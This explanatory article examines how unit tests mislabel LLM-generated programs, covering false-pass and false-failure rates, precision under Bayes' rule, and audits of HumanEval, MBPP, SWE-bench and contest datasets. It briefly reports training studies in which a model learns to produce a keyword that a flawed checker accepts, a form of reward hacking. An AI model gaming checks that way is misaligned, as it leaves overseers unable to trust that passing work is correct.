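# Unit tests as noisy labels: how false passes and false failures distort the choice among LLM-generated programs

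## What does a passed test say about whether a program is correct?

A unit test runs one piece of a program with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. For example, a unit test for a function that reports whether a number is prime might call it with 3 and check that it returns True. Several such tests form a test suite, and a program passes the suite when it passes every test.

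Once large language models could write code, unit tests gained a second use: choosing among the programs a model writes. A model given the same task twice usually writes two different programs, because it generates text partly at random, and one may be right where the other is wrong. In best-of-n selection, a system therefore collects n programs from the model, called candidates, and runs each on the test suite. It records the results in a pass matrix, a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each test, where 1 marks a pass and 0 a failure. A selection rule then uses the table to pick the one program the user receives. A simple rule picks at random among the candidates that passed every test. Another rule, MaxPass, picks the candidate with the most passes, so it returns a program even if no candidate passes the whole suite. The usual score for such a system is pass@1, the share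 of tasks on which graders judge the returned program correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, study a similar procedure with no fixed n. The model writes one candidate at a time, and the first one that passes becomes the answer. Both procedures use the test result to label the program "correct" or "incorrect", and that label can be wrong.

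### Passing and being correct

A program is correct if it does what the task intends on every valid input. A test suite covers only a few of those inputs, so an incorrect program can pass. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) illustrates this with the prime-number task and a suite that tests only the number 3. The program "return n == 3" passes but is wrong about 2, 5, 7 and every other prime.

More tests would catch this program, but passing any practical number of tests would not guarantee that a program is correct. A function of two 32-bit integers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. MBPP, a widely used benchmark of short Python tasks, has an average of 3.1 tests per task (Zhang, 2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*). An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105.

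Researchers in automated program repair, where software searches for a patch that fixes a bug, faced this problem long before language models wrote code. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes the available tests and "correct" only if it meets the actual requirement. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the step from plausible to correct depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether their expected outputs are valid, and whether the tests ran properly. Adding tests helps with coverage but does not confirm that the expected outputs are right. Those outputs have to come from a source such as an existing reference program or a person's reading of the requirements.

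Sometimes it is unclear what a program is meant to do. One task in HumanEval, another benchmark of short Python functions, asks for a function that filters and sorts a list of strings. Stroebl and colleagues found a candidate that raised an error on an empty list, where the larger test suite expected it to return an empty list. They count this as a bug that the original tests missed, but also note that tasks in both benchmarks often don't specify how to handle such edge cases.

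### Four outcomes, two rates and many names

A candidate is either correct or incorrect, and it either passes or fails. That makes four outcomes:

| | Passes the suite | Fails the suite |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct program** | true pass, probability α | false failure, probability 1 − α |
| **Incorrect program** | false pass, probability β | true failure, probability 1 − β |

The true-pass rate α is the probability that a correct program passes, and the false-pass rate β is the probability that an incorrect one does. A perfect suite would have α = 1 and β = 0. A low α and a high β are separate faults, and a suite can have one without the other. A suite with very few tests tends to have a high α and a high β because almost every program passes, while a single mistaken test can reduce α to zero.

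The literature has no settled names for these quantities. Most papers on code generation call a false pass a false positive. Other authors treat a test as a bug detector, so a "positive" is a bug found and a buggy program that passes is a false negative. Hort and Moonen use the term this way in *Codehacks*. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) applies the labels to tests instead of programs, and calls a test a false negative if it passes on the buggy version of a program and fails on the repaired one.

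Papers name these rates differently, so anyone comparing figures across them has to check first which event each rate describes. Stroebl and colleagues call α completeness and 1 − β soundness. *Propose, Solve, Verify* uses the same two words in an all-or-nothing sense: a checker is sound only if every program it accepts is acceptable, and by that standard testing is unsound. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses "detection rate" for the probability that a suite exposes a given incorrect program, which is 1 − β for that one program. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, reverses the two letters: β is the probability that a correct answer passes, and α is the probability that a wrong one does. In *BACE* (2026), a "false pass" is a correct program passing a broken test.

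### What a pass is worth

A user of best-of-n selection needs the precision of a pass, which is the chance that a program is correct given that it passed. α and β instead give the chance that a program passes when its correctness is already known.

Let r be the share of correct programs among the candidates. A share rα of all candidates is correct and passes. A share (1 − r)β is incorrect and passes. Every passing candidate belongs to one of these groups, so by Bayes' rule

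precision = rα / (rα + (1 − r)β).

Suppose a test suite passes 95% of correct programs (α = 0.95) and 20% of incorrect ones (β = 0.20). If 30% of 2,000 candidates are correct, 570 of the 600 correct programs pass, and so do 280 of the 1,400 incorrect ones. Of these 850 passing programs, 67% are correct. If only 5% of the candidates are correct, 95 of the 100 correct programs pass, along with 380 of the 1,900 incorrect ones, so only 20% of the 475 passing programs are correct. The suite is the same in both cases, but in the second, incorrect programs are so numerous that four of them pass for each correct one.

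If the candidates for a task are drawn independently and the selection rule picks at random among those that pass, the precision is also the probability that the returned program is correct, given that at least one candidate passed.

Aksu gives the same result in terms of odds, which are easier to work with. A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by α/β, the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 4.75 here. Odds of 3 to 7 become roughly 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 4. If α and β are equal, a pass carries no information, and if β is larger than α, a pass is evidence against the program. The second case can arise with tests written by a language model, some of which expect the wrong output. *CVeDRL* (2026) derives a threshold for such tests. Under its assumptions, a pass raises the probability of correctness only if the chance that the test's own check is valid exceeds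 1/(1 + c), where c is the average share of a program's branches that the tests reach. If c is one half, more than two thirds of the tests must be valid.

False failures hardly affect the precision, while false passes lower it substantially. When 5% of candidates are correct, eliminating false failures would raise the precision from 20% to just under 21%, but halving the false-pass rate, β, would raise it to 33%. For 90% of passing candidates to be correct, β would have to fall to about 1 in 180. False failures still matter because they remove correct candidates from the pool, and when correct candidates are rare, there may be no other to return.

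When the model is strong, failures need to be interpreted as carefully as passes. If 95% of the candidates are correct and the suite is the same as before, then 4.75% of all candidates are correct programs that fail and 4% are incorrect programs that fail, so more than half of the programs that fail are correct.

How good a label a test suite provides therefore depends on the model and the task. Stroebl and colleagues provide realistic values in their mathematical model of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on HumanEval. There, α is 1, β is 0.25, and the share of correct candidates is 0.87 on easy tasks and 0.13 on hard ones. With these values, the formula gives a 96% chance that a passing program is correct on an easy task and a 37% chance on a hard one.

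The formula also makes the suite look slightly better than it is, because it holds β fixed as r varies. β depends on which mistakes a model makes as well as on the tests. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports that the false-pass rate fell from 86.3% with one test to 60.1% with ten for one model, and from 79.6% to 51.2% for a larger one. The smaller, weaker model produced fewer correct programs, and its wrong programs passed more often.

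### Where "true" correctness comes from

To measure α or β, a researcher must know which programs are correct. Nobody can test a program on every input, so studies use a stronger check than the test suite being evaluated and treat its result as the truth.

The easiest way to check whether a program that passed its tests is correct is to run a larger suite. Stroebl and colleagues studied the original HumanEval and MBPP tests this way, assuming that any program that also passed the extended suites was correct. They first had to remove tasks on which the extended suites were suspect. On 28 MBPP+ tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it, mainly because a comparison function in the extended suite crashed on large numbers. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs from one set of training runs that passed MBPP but failed the extra tests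 of MBPP+. Only 47.57% were verifiably wrong, with a wide interval of 36% to 61% because the cases cluster on a few tasks. The rest included correct programs that failed a defective extra test, programs that failed on inputs the task did not allow, and programs that only ran out of time. Counting every disagreement between the two suites as a false pass would have overstated the number of proven bugs about twofold.

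A second source is competitive programming, where contest websites, called online judges, run each submitted program on hidden tests and publish a verdict. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 1.72 million submissions with such verdicts to estimate how well other test suites separate correct programs from incorrect ones. Professional problem setters write the hidden tests carefully, but the tests still miss some incorrect programs. Codeforces, one of the largest judges, lets contestants attack each other's accepted programs by finding an input that breaks them, and Hort and Moonen counted 393,382 successful attacks. They also cite a study of AtCoder, another judge, that found incorrect programs among the accepted ones for 43.1% of 939 problems. Hidden tests can also reject correct programs, because a test itself can be wrong. Wang and colleagues mention an incorrect test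 even at the 2007 world finals of the main university contest.

Expert review is often the only way to judge whether a large program is correct, but experts disagree. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements for each. All five agreed on 118 of them, or 62%. In another study, reviewers inspected 77 patches whose behaviour differed from the reference solution and had to leave 51 as uncertain. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports how maintainers of three open-source projects judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers, who were not told who wrote the patches, accepted about 68%. They also judged style and adherence to project standards, which explains some of the rejections, so a maintainer's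 rejection is weak evidence of a bug.

Errors in the method used to judge correctness bias the measured rates, often in a predictable direction. If a study uses a larger test suite that still misses some bugs, it counts programs with those bugs as correct, and its estimate of β is too low. If the larger suite contains faulty tests, the study counts some correct programs as false passes, and its estimate of β is too high.

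### Random errors and repeated errors

Two suites can have the same α and β but distribute their errors differently among candidates. A flaky test is one whose result changes between runs of the same program, for instance because a busy machine makes the program exceed its time limit. These errors affect candidates more or less at random, so repeating the test can correct them. If a correct program fails a flaky test 5% of the time, it will fail at least two of three runs less than 1% of the time.

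A gap or a mistake in the test suite produces the same error on every run, so rerunning the tests does not average it out. Suppose the tests for the prime-number function use 2, 3, 4 and 7. A candidate that answers True for 2 and for every odd number passes all four but is wrong about 9. Every other candidate that takes the same shortcut also passes. Now suppose someone adds a fifth test that wrongly expects True for the number 1. Every correct candidate fails that test, while the odd-number program passes it. Zhang found persistent false passes caused by weak test suites in MBPP.

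*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on checkers used in model training, defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and as systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format. The distinction comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), an experiment that deliberately built both types into a checker. Some training runs had verdicts flipped at random. In others, the checker rejected correct answers written in English or accepted any answer containing a certain keyword. Random flips slowed training but left final performance similar, whereas systematic false passes made training stall or collapse. These results are about training, where a model can learn to produce the keyword. In best-of-n selection the model learns nothing, so the harm depends on how many candidates already share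 the mistake that the checker accepts.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), another training study, corrupted test results in the pass matrix in several ways. The errors affected individual cells, all the tests of one candidate, or a whole column, so that one test erred for every candidate in the group. The column pattern is closest to a test with a wrong expected output, but the experiment drew new errors each time a task was repeated, whereas a real mistake in a test persists.

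How much further testing helps depends on whether the checks make the same errors. Aksu shows that each additional check multiplies the odds again, provided the checks err independently of one another. In the example where a pass was right only 20% of the time, a second suite with the same two rates and independent errors would raise the figure to 54%. The figure would stay at 20% if the second suite had exactly the same blind spots, or if the first suite were simply run again and made the same errors each time.

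## How do incorrect programs pass?

An incorrect program passes when no test in the suite both gives it an input that makes it go wrong and checks the part of the result that is wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen the tests of a software-repair benchmark, similarly distinguishes code that the tests never run from behaviour that they run but do not check. A program can also pass because the person or model that wrote it could see the tests and fitted the code to them.

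### Inputs that the tests leave out

Stroebl and colleagues picked ten false passes at random, five from HumanEval and five from MBPP, and read the code. One of them answers HumanEval/30, which asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early code-writing model, produced this line:

`return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]`

The line selects the right numbers but converts each to an integer. For the list [0.5, 2, −1] it returns [0, 2] instead of [0.5, 2]. The original tests contain only integers, which the conversion leaves unchanged, so the program passes every test.

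The task in HumanEval/19 is to sort a string of number words in ascending order, so "three one three" should become "one three three". Code Llama 7B's program goes through a built-in list of the ten number words and keeps each one that occurs in the input. Each word is in the list only once, so the program returns "one three". A test suite can detect this error only if at least one input repeats a word.

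In MBPP/238, the candidate's algorithm itself is wrong. The task is to count the non-empty substrings of a string, but the candidate multiplies each term of the sum by the number of times a letter occurs. When all the letters differ, the multiplier is 1 and the count is right, so "abc" gives 6. But "aa" gives 6 instead of 3.

An incorrect program can even pass tests by luck. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) gives the example of HumanEval/58, which asks for the sorted elements that two lists share. ChatGPT's program sorts them and then converts the result to a set, which in Python does not preserve order. Answers such as [2, 3, 4] still come out sorted because of how Python stores small integers, but when both lists are [6, 8, 1], the program returns [8, 1, 6].

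Edge cases cause the same trouble. In HumanEval/6, a program must return the nesting depth of each group of parentheses in a string. An empty string has no groups, so the natural answer is an empty list. But Code Llama's program returns [0], because Python splits an empty string into one empty piece.

Other programs give the right output too slowly. For HumanEval/15, which asks for the numbers from 0 to n in one string, CodeGen's program adds one number at a time and copies the growing string at each step. It finishes small tests instantly, but on large inputs it exceeds the extended suite's time limit, which is one second or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer. Datasets of contest problems are especially short of large inputs. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that Codeforces does not display tests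 in full if they are longer than about 400 characters, so datasets copied from the site lack the large tests.

Adding more random tests helps, but an incorrect program can still pass many of them. If a program is wrong on a share e of the inputs that a random generator produces, the chance that it passes m independent tests is (1 − e)^m. When e is 1%, the program passes ten tests 90% of the time and a hundred tests 37% of the time. Some mistakes are much rarer. Certain contest programs compare long strings by reducing each to a number, called a hash, and treating strings with equal hashes as equal. These programs can fail when two different strings have the same hash, which almost never happens with random inputs. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that constructs such pairs, and it found a failing input for every program of this kind that it attacked.

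A few well-chosen inputs can detect errors about as well as a much larger set. Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval to an average of 764 tests per task, then cut the average to 16 with a similar ability to detect errors, by keeping a small set of tests that together still caught the same mistakes or covered the same code. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) compared ways of choosing up to 50 inputs per problem for the online judge AtCoder. Random inputs caught 10.9 percentage points fewer of the known buggy programs than the official tests did, while inputs from AI coding agents came within 1.7 points of the official tests.

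### Patches that leave something broken

In a large software project, a patch can fix the reported problem but break something else. SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. In each task, a model must write a patch that resolves an issue, such as a bug report. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. Both versions grade a patch using only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a patch can pass even if it breaks behavior that only the project's other test files check.

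Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran the test files that SWE-bench Verified leaves out of its grading. Of all 877 passing patches that three AI tools had produced for the benchmark, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' own fix passes. One of these patches changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data in an old format. It failed an existing test of the matching decoder but passed the official grading, because the benchmark never runs the file containing that test.

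Running every existing test would catch such patches, but other incorrect patches pass even then. In one issue, the mathematics library SymPy rejected ordinary points with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" whenever the setting "evaluate" was off. The generated patch skips the check when the setting is off, which removes the false error but also lets through points that really have imaginary coordinates. The patch passed because no developer had written a test for imaginary coordinates with "evaluate" off.

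Partial fixes pass in a similar way. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a function crashed when one of its settings was a fraction between 0 and 1. A generated patch stopped the crash for some fractions, but others still raised an error. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django patch that correctly changes how the framework escapes special characters but omits a necessary change to the code that later processes web addresses in the escaped text. The patch passes because the developers' tests check only the escaped text.

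### How often it happens

Papers use "false positive rate" for two quantities. One is β, the share of incorrect programs that pass. The other is the share of passing programs that are incorrect, which is 1 minus the precision.

The early estimate by Li and colleagues is of the second kind. They built AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for contest problems, and the CodeContests dataset to train and test it. They randomly chose 50 problems that one of their smaller models appeared to have solved, and examined one passing program for each by hand. With the tests collected from the web, about 12 per problem, 62% of the passing programs were wrong. They then made new tests by randomly altering existing inputs, and kept an input only if 30 correct programs agreed on the output. They also dropped problems that still had fewer than five tests or whose tests all had the same answer, since a program that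 always prints "YES" could pass those. After both steps, 4% of the passing programs were wrong.

That 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. Part of the fall also came from removing problems rather than from better tests. The new tests did much less to catch slow programs, so the share of passing programs that were either wrong or too slow fell only from 88% to 46%. The same manual check found that 60% of passing programs were wrong on APPS, another dataset of programming problems, and 30% on HumanEval.

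A year later, Liu and colleagues replaced the manual check with a larger suite. Their system, EvalPlus, uses ChatGPT to write difficult inputs, generates many variations of each, and takes the expected outputs from a reference solution. It expanded HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per task to 764. Among the 26 models tested, the largest drop in score was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts per task the score allowed. Two open models that had trailed ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the larger suite. The same method produced MBPP+.

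More recent work measures both error rates on programs with known verdicts. Wang and colleagues did this for CodeContests+, which replaces the CodeContests tests with new ones. A language model writes a program that generates inputs for each problem, and a second model-written program rejects inputs that break the problem's rules. To compare the two datasets, they sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect human submissions for each of 10,166 problems and computed both rates for each problem. On more than 4,000 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the incorrect programs but also at least 90% of the correct ones. A third of the old generated tests had inputs that broke the problem's rules, and the old tests allowed only one answer on many problems that accept several. With about the same number of tests per problem, CodeContests+ had almost twice as many problems on which both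 rates were good.

Shi and colleagues give overall averages for 2,000 of these problems, half with one right answer and half with several. They compare the two datasets with HardTests and TACO, two other collections of contest problems with machine-made tests. In the last row, they add tests from their own system, CodeHacker.

| Tests | False passes (β), one right answer | False failures (1 − α), one right answer | False passes (β), several right answers | False failures (1 − α), several right answers |
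|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7% | 1.0% | 22.3% | 15.3% |
| HardTests | 20.8% | 1.7% | 24.6% | 13.4% |
| TACO | 16.3% | 3.5% | 14.5% | 17.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3% | 4.0% | 16.0% | 3.4% |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 3.6% |

Shi and colleagues removed all rule-breaking inputs before measuring, so the original CodeContests accepts a much larger share of correct programs here than in the earlier comparison. Removing these inputs can also make a suite look weaker. On problems with several right answers, the share of incorrect programs that CodeContests+ caught fell slightly, from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few of them had failed only on rule-breaking inputs.

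For CodeHacker, Shi and colleagues compared the recorded verdict on each submission with the result of the CodeContests+ tests and found about 6,000 problem-submission pairs where the two conflicted. A language model then reads a submission that wrongly passed the tests, tries small inputs to confirm a suspected bug, such as a crash when a graph has two unconnected parts, and writes code that generates an input to break the program. A verified solution supplies the expected output. The most successful model, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 65% of the submissions it attacked. Expert programmers checked 600 randomly chosen successful attacks and found all of them valid.

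The drop to about 4% probably overstates how well the new tests work. CodeHacker designed them to break particular programs that had passed the earlier tests, and the table scores them on submissions to the same problems. Programs with mistakes that CodeHacker had not encountered may well pass more often. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports a smaller drop from a lower starting point. On a random sample of 300 problems, generated tests cut the average β from 8.27% to 2.11%. β rose on none of the problems, which was guaranteed because an extra test can only turn passes into failures.

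Even professional test suites let some incorrect programs through. Xie and colleagues audited 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted, covering 106 problems. They gave a coding agent the problem statement and one accepted solution, but not the official tests or the submissions under audit, and asked for inputs likely to break programs. Eight accepted solutions established the expected output for each input. When a submission's output differed, the researchers compared it with the outputs of a larger pool of accepted programs, and this check cleared 125 submissions. They found 589 submissions, or 2.9%, to be verifiably wrong. Running four more agents raised the total to 906, or 4.4%. Xie and colleagues left out programs that were merely slow, because they could not tell what speed the problem setters meant to require.

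For repositories, the most careful estimate comes from PatchDiff, a tool by Wang, Pradel and Liu. It gives a language model the generated patch and the developers' patch and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. To exclude flaky tests, it runs each test 20 times with each patch. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 passing patches, or 29.6%. A difference in behaviour is not always a mistake, so the researchers judged a sample of 77 of these patches against the issue, the code and the tests. They found 22 certainly wrong, 4 correct and 51 impossible to decide. Half of the 22 fixed the issue but broke something else, and 6 were partial fixes.

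Scaling the 22 up to all 260, and adding 23 patches that failed existing tests but that PatchDiff had missed, gives an estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong. The three tools' reported success rates were therefore about six percentage points too high. The 11%, like AlphaCode's figure, is a share of passing programs, but it can be converted roughly into β. Of the three tools' 1,500 attempts, 623 did not pass. If all 623 were truly wrong, then about 96 of 719 incorrect attempts passed, and β was about 13%.

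*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, reported a much higher share of wrong patches. The researchers read all 251 patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4 that had passed on the full SWE-bench. They judged 32 incorrect and 37 incomplete, and 9 more changed different files or functions from the developers' fix, for a total of 31%. The share was 22% among the 112 patches that passed on SWE-bench Verified.

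Some of those judgements are questionable. A patch that changes a different file from the developers' patch is not necessarily wrong. In the paper's main example of an incorrect fix, the task was to let Django iterate over an ordered set in reverse. Aleithan and colleagues write that the developers' version reverses the whole dictionary underlying the set, while the model's version reverses only its keys. But reversing a dictionary in Python yields only its keys, in reverse order, so the two versions may well behave identically. PatchDiff avoids this kind of error by requiring a test on which the two patches behave differently.

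### One suite, many false-pass rates

A single program either passes or fails a suite without flaky tests, but the false-pass rate β is an average over many incorrect programs, so it depends on which mistakes are common among them. Suppose the tests for HumanEval/30 use only integers, including a zero. A program that wrongly converts numbers to integers passes, and one that wrongly keeps zeros fails. If one model makes the first mistake in 80% of its incorrect programs and the second in the rest, β is 0.8. If another model has these proportions reversed, β is 0.2 on the same tests.

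Two studies of CodeContests measured different error rates. Li and colleagues found that 4% of the passing programs written by a language model were wrong. Shi and colleagues, whose figure is in the table above, found that more than 20% of the incorrect programs people had submitted to contests passed. The studies also used different problems, and only Shi and colleagues removed the invalid inputs. Neither figure predicts how often a present-day model's mistakes would pass.

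Best-of-n candidates usually come from one model, while contest submissions come from thousands of people whose mistakes vary. If a model tends to repeat a mistake that the suite misses, β for that task can be close to 1 even though the suite's average β over human submissions is low. Weaker models also tend to have more of their incorrect programs pass, which becomes important as the number of candidates grows.

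Precision measured in a study does not carry over to a real pool of candidates, because it depends on the share of correct programs. Wang and colleagues fixed that share when they sampled roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect submissions for CodeContests+, which is a sensible way to estimate α and β.

### When the task is ambiguous

A pass can be called false only if the correct behavior is known, and some task descriptions do not specify it. In MBPP/594, the task is to find the difference between the first even and the first odd number in a list. GPT-3.5's program returns the difference without its sign, so it gives 5 for a list that contains 4 and 9. The extended tests subtract the odd number from the even one and therefore require −5, but most people would say that the difference is 5. In MBPP/7, the task is to find all words of at least four characters. A candidate that splits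 the text at spaces fails the extended tests because it returns "long." with its full stop when that word ends a sentence.

Two of the five HumanEval programs in the sample by Stroebl and colleagues are wrong on any reading of the task, because one alters decimal numbers and the other loses duplicates. Two others fail only on empty input and one fails only on speed, and the tasks don't specify requirements for either. Five programs are too few to show how often it is debatable whether a program is wrong.

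Contest problems leave less room for dispute because they state the permitted inputs exactly, but an audit still has to check that its test inputs are permitted. Xie and colleagues confirmed 906 faulty submissions. Their agents had flagged another 1,094 that failed only on inputs the problem statement rules out, so the count would have more than doubled without this check.

Issues in real projects are the least precise task descriptions. The 51 undecidable patches in the PatchDiff sample differ from the developers' fixes in ways the issues don't cover. One of them fixes a crash that prevented users of the plotting library Matplotlib from saving a figure. The generated patch saves the figure without its canvas, the object it is drawn on, and the canvas is still missing when the figure is loaded again. With the developers' patch, the canvas remains available. The only requirement in the issue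 is that saving should work.

These cases set limits on the error rate. The estimate of 11% treats every undecidable patch as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Ambiguity could therefore account for up to two thirds of the higher figure, but it cannot explain the lower one, which is based on patches that violate the issue or break existing behaviour. Nor does ambiguity explain the 589 AtCoder submissions, since each fails on a permitted input with an agreed answer.

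Ambiguity also limits how far stricter tests can reduce false passes, because a new test may enforce one reading of a task that allows several. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that when SWE-ABS researchers wrote extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, they had to revise or remove tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on particular behaviour of the developers' patch.

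## How do correct programs fail?

A correct program fails a test either because the test requires something that the task does not, or because something goes wrong while the test is running. A program has to pass the whole suite, so a single false failure is enough to reject it. If each test had a 0.5% chance of rejecting a given correct program, independently of the others, a suite of 40 tests would reject 18% of correct programs. Adding tests catches more bugs but also increases the chance of rejecting a correct program.

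The simplest fault in a test is a wrong expected output. Tests written by language models often have this fault, but people make the same mistake. Flipt, an open-source tool for switching software features on and off, once had a bug that made its operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The project's tests matched the bug, and SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark in the style of SWE-bench, copied those tests. In one of them, the expected result for "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" is "false", so a program that implements the operator correctly fails.

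### Several right answers, one accepted

Many contest problems have more than one right answer. For example, a problem may ask for any shortest route between two cities, and several routes may be equally short. If the grader compares the program's output with a stored answer as text, a program that finds a different shortest route fails.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, a study of how much models gain from repeated attempts, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran each CodeContests problem's tests on the solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 test-set problems with Python 3 solutions (29%), the tests rejected at least one of those solutions. This figure doesn't give the false-failure rate for programs, because a problem counts whether its tests reject one listed solution or all of them. A few of the rejected solutions may also be wrong, because contest verdicts contain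 errors too.

When a task has several correct answers, contest organisers write a checker, a small program that reads the test input and the candidate's output and verifies that the output meets the task's requirements. For the route problem, a checker would confirm that every step follows a real road, that the route joins the two cities, and that it is as short as the stored answer.

In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write checkers and new tests for 11,682 contest problems. GPT-5 first improves a program that generates test inputs, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The system runs the tests on submissions already known to be correct or incorrect. The system then tells GPT-5 which correct submissions failed and which incorrect ones passed, and GPT-5 revises the generator and the checker. The process stops after three rounds of revision,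 or earlier if the tests accept at least 95% of the correct submissions and reject at least 90% of the incorrect ones.

Cai and colleagues measured the checker's effect by grading submissions with it and then by text comparison. On every dataset they tried, the checker increased the share of correct programs that passed and slightly reduced the share of incorrect programs that failed. The reduction is probably because text comparison rejects any unusual output, including a valid answer from a program that is wrong on other inputs. Once the checker accepts that answer, the suite can catch the program only with an input it gets wrong. A checker with a bug could also accept invalid answers.

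The next table gives average error rates for several sets of tests, measured on about 11 million submissions.

| Tests | False failures (1 − α) | False passes (β) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (96 tests per problem) | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| CodeContests+ (25 tests per problem) | 14.3% | 14.0% |
| CodeContests+ (62 tests per problem) | 15.0% | 11.2% |
| CodeContests+ (97 tests per problem) | 16.2% | 10.7% |
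| HardTests | 31.9% | 10.8% |
| CodeContests-O before revision | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| CodeContests-O after three rounds (40 tests per problem) | 10.6% | 9.1% |

As tests are added across the three CodeContests+ rows, false passes fall and false failures rise. HardTests, which focuses on slow programs and difficult edge cases, rejects almost a third of correct programs. CodeContests-O reduced both errors because known correct submissions exposed the bad tests. Nearly all of the improvement in false failures came in the first round of revision. The final tests still reject more than one correct program in ten, so they fall well short of the 95% target. These figures may be somewhat too favorable, since the submissions that guided the revisions came from the same pool that Cai and colleagues used for scoring.

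Shi and colleagues measured much lower false-failure rates on some of the same datasets, but they used fewer problems and no invalid inputs. Such inputs may therefore explain much of the gap.

### Inputs that break the task's own rules

A contest problem specifies which inputs are allowed, and a correct program may rely on that. If the statement guarantees a positive integer, the program can divide by it without checking for zero. Brown and colleagues found that some of the automatically altered inputs in CodeContests violated such guarantees, for instance by using a zero where only positive numbers are allowed. On an input like that, one correct program may crash, another may print 0 and a third may never finish. The dataset still stores one output as the expected answer, although none is right, and every program that gives a different output fails the test.

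The CodeContests rule that 30 correct programs must agree on the output is a sensible way to filter out wrong answers, but it is weaker against invalid inputs. Thirty programs can happen to treat an invalid zero the same way, and another correct program may treat it differently.

Correct patches can also fail tests in automated program repair. Wu and colleagues describe a study that tested patches on random inputs, using the developers' fix to supply the expected outputs. The tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Follow-up inspection showed that ten of the 16 had been mislabelled and six were false alarms. Some false alarms came from inputs that the function was never meant to handle, and others from imperfections or optimisations in the developers' fix.

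### Names, wording and spacing

Programmers can fix the same bug in different ways. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code, and some changed a different part of the program. But the tests in SWE-bench come from the developers' patch and may rely on details that no other patch would have.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user asked for pyreverse to read type hints, the notes in Python code that indicate what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function named "get_annotation", which their tests import by name but the user's request never mentions. A patch can make pyreverse read type hints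 without this function, but then the import fails, Python cannot load the test file, and none of its tests run.

Tests for error messages and warnings cause similar failures. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a scikit-learn issue in which a user noticed that the "copy" setting had no effect. The obvious repair is to make the setting work, but the developers decided to phase it out, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they chose. The model is not given the discussion in which they settled on that wording, so it would have to guess both the decision and the text of the warning.

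In some tasks the description and the tests contradict each other. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, describes a task about writing a table of contents as text. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* identifies the project as OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The task description specifies the spacing and gives examples with one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so a program that follows the description exactly fails.

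Task descriptions fairly often omit details that a solver needs, such as a required name or an exact string. Wu and colleagues report that the team that built Agentless, a program-repair system, inspected all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and found that 10% of the descriptions lacked such details.

A model can still pass such tests if it remembers the developers' code from its training. One Django task requires an "edit_only" parameter that the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task and mentioned in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. The true-pass rate α of a strict test therefore depends on the model as well as on the test. Among correct candidates, those that happen to resemble the original patch are more likely to pass.

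As one remedy, SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements and interfaces to each task description, so that the model knows which names the tests will use. This makes the tests fairer but changes the task, because the model no longer has to work out those details. The longer description can also contain mistakes.

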